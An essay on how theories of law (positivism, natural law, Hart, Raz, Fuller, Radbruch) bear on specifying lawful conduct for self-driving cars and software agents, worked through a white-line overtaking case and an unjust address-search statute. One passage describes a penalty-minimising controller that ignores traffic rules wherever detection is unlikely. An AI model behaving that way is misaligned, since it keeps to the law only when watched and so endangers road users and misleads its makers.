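# Theories of law and the specification of autonomous machines' behaviour

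## What it means to specify a machine's conduct by law

Law is a system of norms, which are rules and standards that require, forbid or permit conduct, or give someone the power to change what is required, forbidden or permitted. Legislators and judges made nearly all of it with people in mind. Traffic law presupposes a driver, contract law presupposes parties who make and accept offers, and most of criminal law presupposes someone with a guilty mind.

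Machines now perform many of the acts that these bodies of law govern, and they choose those acts in situations that no programmer listed in advance. Prakken (2016), in *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law*, gives the examples of a self-driving car on a public road, an information system that decides who may see sensitive personal records, a fridge that orders food when stocks run low, and a care robot that spills coffee over somebody's tablet. The designer of a conventional machine can often rule out unwanted behaviour beforehand. Prakken argues that such guarantees lose most of their value once a system's inputs and behaviour become hard to predict. The machine itself then needs explicit rules or trained habits that lead it to act lawfully.

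Somebody must therefore define "lawful" precisely enough to build it into a machine, which means deciding which norms count as law, what those norms require in a given situation, and what the machine should do when the law conflicts with good sense. Philosophers of law have long disagreed on these questions. Legal positivists hold that what the law is depends on social facts such as enactment and judicial practice, and not necessarily on moral merit. Natural law theorists hold that law is necessarily subject to moral or rational standards. Interpretivists such as Ronald Dworkin hold that the law is what follows from the principles that best fit and justify past legal decisions. Legal realists explain law by what courts and officials actually do. These views can lead to different specifications for the same machine.

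### The white line

An automated car is driving along a two-way road in Great Britain. Two white lines run down the middle, and the one nearer the car is solid. An obstacle ahead is holding the car up, and the car cannot pass it without crossing the solid line. In variant A the obstacle is a stationary, broken-down van. In variant B it is a cyclist riding at 12 mph.

Most British drivers learn the relevant rule from the Highway Code, the official guide for road users. Under rule 129, a driver must not cross or straddle the solid line unless it is safe and the driver needs to enter adjoining premises or a side road. The driver may also cross it, if necessary and if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a pedal cycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less. Rule 165 bans overtaking across such a line and refers back to rule 129.

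The binding text is in Schedule 9 to *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016*, here as revised to March 2026. Paragraph 9 of Part 7 requires every vehicle on such a stretch to keep the solid line on its right-hand side. The paragraph then lifts that requirement in eight cases, and in each of them only if crossing is both safe and necessary:

- (a) to enter land or premises beside the road, or another road joining it;
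- (b) to pass a stationary vehicle;
- (c) owing to circumstances outside the driver's control;
- (d) to avoid an accident;
- (e) to pass a road maintenance vehicle that is in use, is moving at no more than 10 mph and displays a prescribed sign at its rear;
- (f) to pass a pedal cycle moving at no more than 10 mph (in England, also an electric scooter in an official trial);
- (g) to pass a horse that someone is riding or leading at no more than 10 mph;
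- (h) to comply with a direction from a constable or traffic officer in uniform, or from a traffic warden.

A designer who worked from rule 129 alone would miss (c), (d) and (h). The resulting car would treat a swerve across the line to avoid a collision as a breach, although the regulations expressly allow it.

The same marking also prohibits stopping along that stretch, with separate exceptions, such as when circumstances outside the control of the person in charge prevent the vehicle from continuing. The regulations therefore also cover waiting behind the van.

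The regulations require "every vehicle" to keep the line on the right, but section 36 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* makes it an offence for "a person driving or propelling a vehicle" to fail to comply with the sign. If nobody is driving, the regulations still describe what the vehicle has to do, but it is much less obvious who commits the offence.

### Kinds of norm

The requirement to keep the line on the right is an *obligation* because it makes an action compulsory. A *prohibition* forbids an action and can be restated as an obligation to refrain, so a duty to keep to the left of the line is nearly equivalent to a ban on crossing it. A *permission* allows an action without requiring it. The eight exceptions work as permissions, since they lift the requirement without imposing a duty to overtake.

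A *power* is the capacity to change what people must, must not or may do. Section 36(5) of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* gives the national authority the power to make regulations specifying the signs for which a court can disqualify an offending driver. Private persons hold powers too. When somebody orders milk and the shop accepts, both sides acquire new duties, and a fridge that places the order does so on its owner's behalf. Pagallo (2016), in *Even Angels Need the Rules*, takes up a related distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, between primary rules, which govern conduct, and secondary rules, which let people create, modify and abolish primary rules. Pagallo argues that even a population of morally perfect robots would need secondary rules in order to coordinate. A constable who waves traffic across the white line changes what the car may lawfully do, and a specification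 that contains only a fixed list of obligations and prohibitions cannot represent that change.

Norms also differ in how much they settle in advance. A *rule*, in the narrow sense, fixes its content beforehand, as a 30 mph speed limit does. A *standard* names a quality and leaves someone to judge whether the conduct had it. In the Highway Code, the speed limits in rule 124 are rules in this sense, and the ban on driving "without due care and attention" in rule 144 is a standard. Many norms mix the two. The white-line exceptions combine a rule ("10 mph") with standards ("safe" and "necessary").

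Prakken describes a case that depended on a standard. Google had capped its experimental cars at 25 mph in 35 mph zones for safety, and Californian police stopped one that was doing 24 mph with a long queue behind it. The state's traffic code forbids driving slowly enough to hold up the "normal and reasonable" flow of traffic, except where safety requires the low speed. The car's speed was not in doubt, but knowing it did not settle whether the car had broken the law, because that also depended on what was reasonable and what was necessary.

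### Three meanings of "correct action"

Someone who asks whether the car acted correctly may want to know whether the act was lawful, morally justified, or unlikely to be punished, and these questions can have different answers.

In *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, Müller (2017) separates the lawful from the ethical, since a legal act may be unethical and an ethical act illegal. He criticises five principles for robotics published in 2010 by the EPSRC, a British research funder, all of which are phrased in terms of what "should" happen. Müller objects that this wording makes existing legal duties look optional and displaces ethical demands that go further than the law. One principle says that robots should comply with existing laws "as far as is practicable", but Müller points out that nobody can normally plead that they obeyed the law as far as was practicable.

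The third meaning is the easiest to build into a machine by accident. Prakken mentions drivers who keep pace with a queue moving a few miles an hour above the limit, and pedestrians who wait at a red light at night with no traffic in sight. Such speeding is illegal but widely accepted, and most people would forgive a pedestrian who crossed. Penalties for either are presumably rare. If a controller is built to minimise expected penalties, it assigns crossing a white line an expected penalty of *p* × *F*, where *p* is the probability of a penalty and *F* is its size. On an empty road with no camera, *p* is close to zero, so the line has almost no effect on what the controller does, although the legal obligation is the same as on a busy road. A controller that imitates recordings of ordinary drivers has a similar defect, because it will reproduce whatever breaches those drivers habitually commit.

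British legislation on self-driving vehicles uses a version of the first meaning. Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which an official copy from August 2024 marked as not yet in force, a vehicle travels "legally" if it does so with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, whether or not anyone would detect it. Because the test concerns risk, a vehicle could meet it and still commit an occasional infraction, whereas a court trying a driver under section 36 judges one particular crossing.

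The schools disagree about how much the three meanings differ. Natural law theorists would deny that legality and moral justification are wholly independent, and a realist, who looks to what officials do, will see less difference between an unlawful act and a punishable one.

### A court and a machine

Before self-driving cars, most research on computers and law aimed to help lawyers and officials do legal work. Prakken asks how much of this research applies to a machine that has to assess its own conduct, and finds that the two settings differ in ways that matter for design.

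A court mostly judges past conduct, and it can take months to decide whether a driver who crossed the line last March committed an offence. The car has to assess a crossing before making it, and it has to finish before the gap in the oncoming traffic closes. Facts also reach a court as evidence that the parties dispute. One witness may put the cyclist's speed at 8 mph and another at 14. Prakken concludes that autonomous systems face no evidential problems in the legal sense. That seems right in that no opposing party in the car disputes the facts. But the car still has only a sensor estimate of the cyclist's speed, with some error, to compare with a sharp limit of 10 mph, and it lacks the devices that courts use when facts stay uncertain, such as burdens of proof.

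Courts also have to justify their decisions, whereas on Prakken's account a machine only has to produce legally acceptable behaviour, and if something goes wrong, a log file may be enough to explain it to a judge. This is the most doubtful of his contrasts. A log of the car's position and steering shows that the car crossed the line, but not that crossing was necessary, unless it also records what the sensors measured and which alternatives were available. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on designing AI systems to operate in accordance with law, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) put far more weight on reasons. They suggest that requiring AI systems to give legally valid justifications could help keep their conduct appropriate where direct human oversight is no longer practical.

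An autonomous car's task is to reach a destination, and legality is one consideration among several, whereas a court's whole task is to classify conduct in legal terms. Prakken therefore calls the car's behaviour rule-guided rather than rule-governed. The car's legal problems are mostly mundane, since it has to drive within the traffic regulations but never has to apportion blame for a crash. Even so, Prakken thinks the software that public offices use for routine benefit and tax decisions is unlikely to be adequate for the car. That software relies on an official who puts the facts into legal terms before the program runs and can override the result afterwards, and the car has no such official on board.

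### The responsible human and the maker

None of this requires the car itself to have legal duties. Prakken points out that even if a human remains liable for everything the machine does, that human needs the machine to behave in a way that keeps the human within the law. Whether AI agents could become legal actors in their own right is a separate matter.

However, the law can move responsibility for lawful driving from the person in the vehicle to the company that specified the vehicle's behaviour. Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which also did not take effect when the Act became law, creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so. Subject to conditions, that person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, regulators may instead impose sanctions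 on the company responsible for it under the authorisation scheme.

Sanctions of this kind regulate the maker. They give a firm a motive to build a law-abiding car, but the firm still has to work out what such a car should do behind a cyclist. Kolt and colleagues reserve the term *legal alignment* for integrating law and legal methods into the design and operation of AI systems themselves, such as designing the car to keep to its side of the line. They say that legal alignment complements regulation but cannot replace it, particularly where somebody has to pay for harm, and that it does not require giving AI systems rights or legal personhood.

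Kolt and colleagues divide legal alignment into three pathways. In the first, a system follows the content of the law that would bind a human in its place. A system that markets a product, for example, would make no fraudulent claims, whether or not the law of fraud applies to it. The second uses methods of legal interpretation to guide a system's reasoning where its instructions are ambiguous or don't cover the situation. For example, the canons that judges use to interpret statutes could be applied to the written principles that AI developers train their models on. The third uses legal institutions as a blueprint. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, limits an agent's authority and sometimes requires the agent to ask for clarification, and the designer of a software agent could copy both features. The white-line case belongs mainly to the first pathway, though interpreting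 the words "safe" and "necessary" also involves the second.

The survey also lists choices a designer on that pathway faces: which jurisdiction's law to follow, which areas of law, which method of interpretation, and whether to aim for formal guarantees of compliance or only a high probability of it. Kolt and colleagues deliberately stay neutral on the philosophical disputes behind those choices, citing Hart, Dworkin and Joseph Raz without deciding between them. That is reasonable for a survey meant to attract broad agreement, but a designer has less room for neutrality, because someone has to decide whether the car's specification starts from rule 129, Schedule 9, or what the police on that road enforce.

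## Finding the binding rules by their source: legal positivism

A legal positivist would start the car's specification from Schedule 9, because a minister made it under powers that Parliament had granted. The Highway Code restates much of the rule for drivers, and police practice shows how often it is enforced, but on this view neither makes a rule binding. Whether a rule is law doesn't depend on its merit either, so a designer who finds the 10 mph threshold for passing a cyclist absurdly low must still use it in the specification.

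### Where the chain of validity stops

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen (1881–1973) described a legal system as a chain of authority. A by-law is valid because a corporation made it using powers from the legislature, the legislature granted those powers in the way the constitution provides, and an earlier constitution provided for that constitution. The chain ends at a first constitution that no earlier norm authorises. Kelsen held that only a norm can make another norm valid, so the first constitution could not get its validity from a fact, such as the power of the people who wrote it. He concluded that anyone who treats the law as binding has to presuppose a *basic norm* that the first constitution is to be obeyed. A person can presuppose this norm without thinking it good or just.

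The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* objects that Kelsen's account draws the boundaries between legal systems in the wrong places. The British Parliament lawfully created Canada's constitution of 1982. A program that traced each authorisation upwards from a Canadian statute would therefore end at that Parliament and classify Canadian and English law as one system. But English law is not binding in Canada, and a British attempt to repeal the Canadian constitution would have no legal effect there.

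Kelsen also held that every law is really an instruction to courts to impose a sanction if somebody does a certain thing. Section 36 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* fits that description quite well, since it makes a person guilty of an offence under certain conditions. But a sanction has many conditions, including the court's jurisdiction and the offender's legal capacity, and the form of the instruction does not show which of them people have a duty to avoid. A designer who worked out the car's duties from penal provisions alone would have the same problem. Schedule 9 is easier to work from because it states directly what vehicles must do.

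H. L. A. Hart replaced Kelsen's presupposition with a social fact. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) imagines a community with only primary rules, which govern conduct directly. Its members have no procedure for settling doubts about what the rules are, no way to change them deliberately, and nobody with authority to decide whether someone has broken one. Secondary rules of recognition, change and adjudication remedy these defects. The *rule of recognition* specifies the features that make a rule one of the community's own, such as appearing on a certain list or coming from a certain legislature. Hart adds that acknowledging the written rules as the proper way to settle doubts matters more than writing them down. A car maker's private database of traffic rules lacks that acknowledgement, however complete it is.

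In the next chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart traces the validity of a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council. The by-law is valid because the council made it under an order of the Minister of Health. The order is valid because a statute empowered the minister to make it, and the statute is valid because what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. The inquiry stops at this last rule, the rule of recognition, because no further rule supplies a test for its validity. Hart compares it to the standard metre bar in Paris, since people tested all other measurements against the bar and could not sensibly test the bar itself. The rule is neither valid nor invalid. It exists because courts, officials and private persons do identify the law that way, which an observer can check. Hart can therefore explain how former colonies came to have separate legal systems. They had one when their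 courts stopped treating Westminster's enactments as a test of local law, whatever the origin of their constitutions.

Joseph Raz (1939–2022) separated law from morality more sharply. His *sources thesis* holds that people can identify what the law is from social facts alone, without moral argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his reasoning from the idea that law claims authority. A practical authority mediates between people and the reasons that apply to them, and its directives are justified only if following them makes people more likely to do what those reasons require. Directives can help in this way only if people can tell what the directives require without going back to the underlying reasons. Whoever fixed the 10 mph limit presumably weighed the danger of oncoming traffic against the nuisance of driving slowly behind a bicycle. The limit would be useless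 if drivers had to redo that weighing to find out what it was.

### What separability leaves open

Positivists often summarise their view as the *separability thesis*, which holds that laws do not necessarily satisfy any demand of morality. The thesis allows that most laws are good, that moral ideals explain why legislatures passed them, and that no legal system would survive unless people thought it just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a poor definition of positivism. Law and morality have some necessary connections (law always deals with moral matters, for example), and positivists only need to deny that a rule's existence as law depends on its merits.

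The thesis also does not imply that anyone should obey the law. Jeremy Bentham and John Austin, the founders of modern positivism, were utilitarians who thought that whether to obey depends on the consequences. Hart thought that fairness can create a duty to obey, but not a duty to obey unfair or pointless laws. Raz denied that people have even a provisional general duty to obey the law of a just state. According to Hart, Kelsen by contrast held that nobody can consistently regard a legal rule as valid while accepting a moral rule that forbids what the legal rule requires. Hart says he avoided the term "basic norm" partly to distance himself from that position.

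A positivist designer can therefore mark a norm as valid and still build a car that breaks it in some circumstances. The specification needs separate fields for "valid" and "to be followed", because a norm's source determines only whether it is valid. Natural law theorists dispute whether a wicked rule can be valid at all.

### A clause about cruelty

The US constitution prohibits "cruel and unusual punishment", and whether a punishment is cruel looks like a moral question. Suppose a prison service uses software to propose disciplinary measures, and the software must never propose an unlawful one.

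*Inclusive positivists* hold that moral considerations can help determine what the law is if the sources give them that role, as this clause does. On their view, a cruel measure is unlawful even before any court has considered it, so the software must find the clause and then reason morally about whether the proposed measure is cruel. *Exclusive positivists*, including Raz, hold that the clause directs judges to reason morally but does not make morality part of the law. On this view, the software would look up the clause, the decisions that apply it and any statute on permitted measures. If a court with authority has ruled on the measure, that ruling settles the matter. Otherwise, the software should report the gap to someone with the power to decide.

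One argument for the exclusive side compares morality to arithmetic. If a tax statute charges 8% a year on overdue accounts, an official has to calculate compound interest to apply it, but this hardly makes mathematics part of the law, because no legislature can amend or repeal it. In programming terms, the statute calls an external library. Morality would be another library that courts can use but cannot rewrite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this plausible but admits that exclusive positivists have trouble explaining the moral concepts that laws contain. For example, if a clause uses the word "cruel", somebody must work out what is cruel to know what the clause requires.

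Neither inclusive nor exclusive positivism removes moral judgment from a new case. They differ over whether the software would be discovering existing law or proposing an answer that still needs a legal decision. The exclusive version is easier to audit, because anyone can check whether a court has ruled.

Before choosing either, the designer should check how courts have used the word. The Supreme Court of Canada treats a publication as obscene only if it is "harmful", by which it means what the community regards as degrading or intolerable. Although the word is moral, the standard is social, so a machine applying it would need evidence about community attitudes. Precedent can also detach a word from its moral sense over time. For example, legal "murder" may not require an intention to kill.

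### The source register

A designer can turn the positivist account into a procedure by building a register of sources and tracing every entry back to something officials accept as a source of law. Four entries for the white-line road, including an invented council order, might look like this:

| Entry | Issued by | Rank | Territory | In force | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road Traffic Act 1988, section 36 | Parliament | Act | Great Britain | From 15 May 1989 | Revised text for the date of travel |
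| Traffic Signs Regulations 2016, Schedule 9, Part 7, paragraph 9 | Secretary of State | Regulations under Acts | Great Britain; one exception is wider in England | From 22 April 2016 | Revised text, with the exception for trial scooters |
| Lane closure order | County council | Order under an Act | 200 metres of one road | 1–14 October 2026 | Original |
| Highway Code, rule 129 | Government | Guidance | Great Britain | Current edition | Current edition |

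Each entry needs to be a provision rather than a whole instrument, because parts of the same instrument can apply in different places. The exception for trial electric scooters applies only in England, so labelling all of Schedule 9 "Great Britain" would be wrong. Each entry should also link to an official copy. Hart observes that legal systems usually accept such a copy as sufficient proof of enactment, so the designer need not investigate how Parliament voted.

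Rule 129 belongs in the register even though it imposes no duty by itself. Under section 38 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, failing to observe the Code is not in itself an offence, but a court may rely on the failure when deciding whether someone is liable. The program must not treat rule 129 as a low-ranking law that competes with Schedule 9.

Court decisions are harder to record as rules, because a judgment settles a particular dispute and may never state a general rule. Hart calls the step from decisions to rules "a somewhat shaky inference". The entry for a judgment should therefore record the court and the facts, and a separate field should give the general rule a lawyer has inferred from the judgment, along with the lawyer's name.

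The register does not record how often people comply with each rule. Hart points out that a rule can be valid even if most people ignore it, unless the system has a special rule that removes obsolete laws. For example, a speed limit that nearly every driver exceeds stays in the register unchanged.

### A conflict between two entries

Lawyers have three standard rules for conflicts between norms. A higher norm overrides a lower one, a more specific norm overrides a more general one, and a later norm overrides an earlier one. Lawyers usually apply these rules in that order, so an old rule about one bridge still applies after a new rule about bridges in general is made. Hart treats ranking as part of the rule of recognition, as when English courts place statute above common law. Specificity and date work more like presumptions about what the lawmaker meant, and a lawmaker can displace them with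 clear wording.

Suppose the council's order closes the left-hand lane for resurfacing and requires all vehicles on the stretch to use the right-hand lane. Schedule 9 requires the same vehicles to keep the white line on their right. Waiting would not resolve the conflict, because the marking also prohibits stopping. In practice, a council would probably cover the line.

The program first checks validity, place and date. Each entry traces to an Act of Parliament, and both apply here on 5 October. On 15 October the order would have expired, so there would be no conflict. The program then looks for exceptions, since a norm does not conflict with another if its own exception applies. Schedule 9 permits a crossing that is safe and is necessary because of circumstances outside the driver's control, and a closed lane plausibly qualifies. If it does, the car may cross and the program can stop checking.

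But suppose a court has confined this exception to sudden events. The program now needs the conflict rules, starting with rank. Nothing in the chain of authority supports numbering the types of instrument so that ministers' regulations rank above council orders. With that numbering, the regulations would prevail and no car could lawfully pass the roadworks. Hart distinguishes between a source's rank and where its authority comes from. English custom, for example, ranks below statute but does not get its authority from statute. Similarly, the regulations and the order both get their authority from Acts, but this does not show which ranks higher. The register should record rank as a relation between two sources, together with the provision or decision that establishes it.

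If no Act or court has ranked the council's order and Schedule 9, the program next compares their specificity. Norm *A* is more specific than norm *B* if the situations that *A* covers are a proper subset of those that *B* covers. Every vehicle subject to the order is also subject to Schedule 9, but not vice versa, so the order prevails and the car takes the right-hand lane. The order is also the later of the two.

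The three rules for resolving conflicts do not settle every case. For example, a rule about lorries on all roads overlaps with a rule about all vehicles on one bridge, but neither contains the other. If both come from the same Act and have the same date, the program should report an unresolved conflict instead of choosing a rule by its position in the file.

### Which country's law, and which parts of it

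The conflict rules work only inside one legal system. Kolt and colleagues list the options for choosing that legal system: where the AI system operates, where its servers are, or where its developer, its deployer, its user or the people affected by its actions are located. They note that it is also unclear whether legislators, courts, developers or users get to choose. To implement the choice, they suggest using location data, information about the user, agreements that name a jurisdiction, and a regularly updated legal knowledge base for each jurisdiction that the AI system can query before it acts.

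The road the car is on determines which traffic rules apply to it. It is harder to tell which law applies to a shopping agent, because it may act for a user in Leeds, run on servers in Ireland and buy from a shop in Germany. A positivist would point out that the law itself limits the developer's choice, because each legal system has its own rules, known as conflict of laws, about when its courts apply domestic or foreign law. The register needs entries for those rules too.

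Two legal systems can also differ on which law applies in the same territory. Hart imagines a British statute declaring that Tsarist law is still the law of Russia. English courts would have to apply the statute, but it would not change which legal system existed in Russia. There is no shared ranking of English and Russian sources, because no body of officials accepts a rule of recognition covering both. When two systems both have rules covering a purchase, a cautious agent could satisfy both if possible, and otherwise ask its user or decline.

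Kolt and colleagues also have designers select areas of private law (agency, tort, property) and public law (criminal, constitutional, international). The positivist objects more strongly to this, because a norm's source is what makes it binding. Data protection law still applies to a car's cameras even if the developer encodes only traffic law. Leaving an area out may be reasonable when the machine cannot plausibly breach it, but the register should list the omission as a known gap.

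### A practice that nobody has written down

This lets people check whether a rule is valid without agreeing about morality. Two engineers who disagree about whether cyclists deserve more protection can still agree on whether paragraph 9 was in force last Tuesday, and an auditor can repeat the search.

Checking a rule's source can miss something that matters, though. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) criticizes the law's approach to consent as positivist because it looks to what the person said or did. Singh also asks whether consent is right when it comes from someone desperate. A positivist could accept this as a criticism of the law of consent, but it does not show that anyone has misidentified that law.

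A more fundamental difficulty is that the rule at the top of the register is a practice of officials, so the designer can only write a description of it, which may be inaccurate or go out of date. Hart notes that courts seldom state the rule of recognition and mostly show it in how they identify particular laws. The practice can also break down. In South Africa in the early 1950s, the courts declared certain measures of the legislature invalid. The legislature created a special court, which reversed those judgments, and the ordinary courts then declared the special court's judgments void. A register built during that dispute would have needed two incompatible top entries. Even without such a dispute, the claim that officials accept the rule is empirical, and the study *H.L.A. Hart's secondary rules* only begins to test it against what British officials think.

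Positivists reply that such breakdowns are rare and local. Hart observes that most South African legal business went on as before because it did not touch the disputed point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that lawyers almost never disagree about whether what Parliament enacts is law. This reply is convincing for a self-driving car in Britain, but much less so for a software agent that does business in a territory with rival governments. The register for such an agent needs a way to mark a source as contested.

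### When the sources run out

Sources also leave questions unanswered. If nobody is driving the car, the register may contain no provision or judgment that identifies the offender under section 36. Ronald Dworkin took cases like this as evidence against positivism. He observed that judges in hard cases argue about what the law already is and rely on principles that no single social rule validates. This is part of his case for interpretivism, which holds that the law can include principles that no source states. If he is right, adding entries cannot make the register complete.

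One positivist reply is that hard cases are an unrepresentative sample, because courts deal with disputes while a large body of settled law guides everyone else. Another separates disagreement about sources from disagreement about content. Lawyers who argue over what makes a contract term "unfair" agree on which statute they are reading, much as critics who argue over the meaning of *Jane Eyre* agree that Brontë wrote it. Positivists also deny that they ever promised a complete guide to decisions, since judges rely on logic as well as statutes, even though nobody enacted it. Hart describes an intermediate class of "permissive" sources, such as the writings of a French jurist, which an English judge may properly use, but need not, when no binding source settles the case. On this account, a court that decides an open question exercises discretion, and its decision then becomes a source.

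The legal philosopher Mark Greenberg presses the objection further, using the principle of lenity, under which courts read vague criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Lenity changes what a statute requires but is not part of the statute's meaning. Positivists answer that lenity also has a source, in the settled practice of the courts. If so, the register needs entries for rules of interpretation alongside the rules they modify. A designer should handle the entry for lenity with care, because the principle protects defendants from punishment under unclear laws, and a designer who used it to make a car resolve every doubt in favour of crossing the line would be applying it for a different purpose.

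These replies defend positivism as a theory of what law is, partly by conceding that law does not decide every case. A judge who finds no answer in the sources has the authority to make one, but the car has no such authority, so its designer must decide in advance what it does when its register returns no answer.

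## Deciding whether an unjust rule binds: natural law

The register can also return a clear answer that is monstrous. Suppose a parliament validly enacts a statute ordering public bodies to find the home addresses of a religious minority so that the police can detain its members. A ministry assigns the task to a software agent with access to tax and school records. The statute traces back to the top of the register, nothing has repealed it, and no exception for emergencies applies. A law-following AI, meaning an agent designed to refuse unlawful orders, would have no ground for refusing this order.

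A positivist would mark an unjust statute as valid and then ask separately whether anyone should follow it. Many natural law theorists would either object to marking it valid or call it law only in a reduced sense. They disagree about which, and the choice affects what a designer can build from their theories.

### Void, defective, or not binding in conscience

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, defined law as an ordinance of reason for the common good, made and promulgated by whoever has care of the community. A human law can be unjust because it serves the ruler's greed, exceeds the lawmaker's authority, or distributes burdens unfairly. Aquinas called such laws acts of violence rather than laws. He held that they do not bind in conscience, except perhaps where disobedience would cause scandal or disorder. He made no such exception for laws that command what God forbids,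 which he said nobody may obey. Someone might therefore have reason to pay an unfair tax, but not to obey an order to commit a serious wrong, such as the order to carry out the address search.

Not all natural law theorists treat unjust statutes as void, though the slogan "an unjust law is no law" suggests they do. John Finnis, whose *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) revived natural law theory in the English-speaking world, starts from the *central case* of law, in which a legitimate authority makes rules for the common good. He treats unjust laws as departures from this case. They can be valid within their legal system, but they lack the moral authority that law has in the central case. A citizen may still have some reason to comply if open disobedience would weaken an otherwise just system. Finnis's answer is therefore that an unjust law can be valid but not binding in conscience,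 which a positivist could also accept.

Beyleveld and Brownsword (1985) take the stricter view in *The Practical Difference between Natural-Law Theory and Legal Positivism*, saying that they would not knowingly speak of "unjust laws" at all. For them, a rule is fully valid only if it is not itself immoral, officials administer it in a morally legitimate way, and it comes from a morally legitimate source. The first condition requires only that a rule not be immoral, so a rule about which side of the road to drive on meets it despite having no moral content of its own. The 10 mph limit for passing a cyclist also meets it, even if 12 mph would have been wiser.

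In 1946 the German jurist Gustav Radbruch, a former justice minister, proposed what is now called *Radbruch's formula*. A judge should apply an unjust statute, because legal certainty also has value, unless the statute's conflict with justice is intolerable. Radbruch added that an enactment is not law at all if lawmakers did not aim at justice and deliberately denied the equality at the core of justice. The address statute fails both tests. The formula is harder to program than its threshold form suggests, because "intolerable" is a standard that nobody has supplied a unit for measuring.

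Jonathan Crowe draws a similar distinction between defective law and non-law, but by a different argument. In a Cambridge Blog summary of his book *Natural Law and the Nature of Law*, he compares law to a chair. An uncomfortable chair is defective, but an object with arms and legs but no seat isn't a chair. He argues that law's function is to mark the limits of permissible conduct by creating a sense of social obligation. A badly drafted statute does this poorly, so it is defective law. An enactment that cannot do it at all is not law. Crowe's example is an imaginary Eldest Child Act, which requires parents to kill their eldest child or pay a nominal fine. It never becomes law because almost nobody would accept it.

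Crowe's test is of limited help with the address statute. The Eldest Child Act fails because it is too repugnant for people *generally* to accept. But if most of the population approves of detaining the minority, the address statute may create a sense of obligation among everyone except its victims. A machine designed to use general acceptance as the test would protect majorities, but not unpopular minorities, from their legislature.

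The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller focused more on how lawmakers make rules than on what the rules require. In *The Morality of Law* (1964) he set out eight requirements: rules must be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must apply them as announced. In his view, a system that fails completely on any one of these is not a legal system, while partial failure makes the law defective to some degree.

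Software could check several of Fuller's requirements using the register alone. It could flag a rule whose effective date precedes its publication, or two rules that no vehicle can satisfy together, as with the council's lane order if no exception applied. But a carefully drafted address statute could meet all eight requirements. This is roughly Hart's objection that Fuller's principles are compatible with very great iniquity. Fuller believed that governments that respect these principles seldom pursue evil ends. That may be true, but it doesn't help a designer when such a government does pursue them.

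### The informer's defence

Hart and Fuller argued about these questions in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958, using a case from Nazi Germany. In 1944 a woman who wanted to be rid of her husband reported remarks he had made against Hitler while on leave from the army. A court sentenced him to death under statutes that punished statements harmful to the regime, but the authorities sent him to the front instead. In 1949 a West German court tried the woman for unlawfully depriving him of his liberty. She answered that the statutes had made his imprisonment lawful.

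In Hart's account, the court convicted her on the ground that the statute offended the conscience of all decent people. He later accepted that the report he relied on was wrong and that the court had not declared the statute void. The argument works just as well with an imaginary case.

Hart held that the statute was law, however evil. In his view, the only honest options were to let the woman go unpunished, or to pass a retroactive statute and admit that punishing her meant sacrificing an important principle. Declaring the Nazi statute void would hide that the court was choosing between two evils.

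Fuller doubted that there had been much law to respect. The Nazi government had used secret enactments and had legalised killings after the event, and its courts disregarded the wording of statutes when that suited the party. He thought the courts had also stretched a statute aimed mainly at public remarks to cover what a soldier said to his wife. He complained that Hart's account treated the regime's output as ordinary law with wicked content. Although he disagreed with Hart about whether the Nazi statute had been law, he agreed that Germany should have passed a retroactive statute, which he said would mark a clean break with the past.

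The statutes in this case allowed the woman to report her husband but did not require her to. A software agent that came across a dissident's messages would be in a similar position if the law encouraged reports without requiring them. The agent could stay silent without breaking any rule, so its designer would not need to decide whether the statute was void. Many of the worst acts an unjust legal system makes possible are optional in this way, and a designer who treats "lawful" as a sufficient reason to act will miss that the agent can decline.

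### What the label changes

Positivists have often said that natural law theory leads to bad practical attitudes. Either people will disobey every law they dislike, because an immoral rule is not law, or they will obey everything officials call law, because law must be moral. Beyleveld and Brownsword think both inferences are fallacies. Let *V* mean that a rule is legally valid, *E* that there is a moral right to enforce it, and *O* that there is a moral obligation to comply with it. Their position is:

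- *V* if and only if *E*
- if *V*, then *O*
- *O* does not imply *V*

People may still be obliged to do what an invalid rule requires. A ban on killing issued by usurpers is invalid on a natural law account, but everyone still has a duty not to kill. It would therefore be a mistake to write a program that skips every rule marked invalid. A designer who follows natural law theory needs separate fields for "valid" and "to be followed", as a positivist does.

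Beyleveld and Brownsword give an example of a duty to comply with an invalid rule. An illegitimate regime decrees that it will execute the families of men with long hair. A man may then have a moral duty to cut his hair, because his family's lives matter more than his right to wear it as he likes. But his duty gives the regime no right to carry out the executions. The distinction between complying with an invalid rule and enforcing it is useful for classifying machines. A car that stops at an illegitimate regime's checkpoint to protect its passengers is complying, while the software agent that looks up addresses is enforcing. Beyleveld and Brownsword hold that there is never a moral right to enforce an invalid rule.

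Beyleveld and Brownsword concede that natural law theory and positivism do not necessarily lead to different conduct. Two engineers could share every moral and factual belief but hold different concepts of law. The natural lawyer would label the address statute "not law", and the positivist would label it "law, too evil to apply", but both would build an agent that refuses. Beyleveld and Brownsword cite Dworkin's similar remark about judges asked to apply the American Fugitive Slave Acts. He said that what matters is what the judges do, not which label they use.

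The label might still influence people who are less consistent than the two engineers. Radbruch thought the belief that "law is law" had helped make Germans subservient to the Nazi state. Hart called this naive and suggested that people who think evil rules can be law are more likely to stay critical of law. Beyleveld and Brownsword point out that Hart had no more evidence than Radbruch. Either claim would need a theory of how ideas about law shape people's attitudes, and nobody had one. A developer today could at least run a small experiment by giving two copies of a model the same moral instructions in the two vocabularies and comparing what they refuse.

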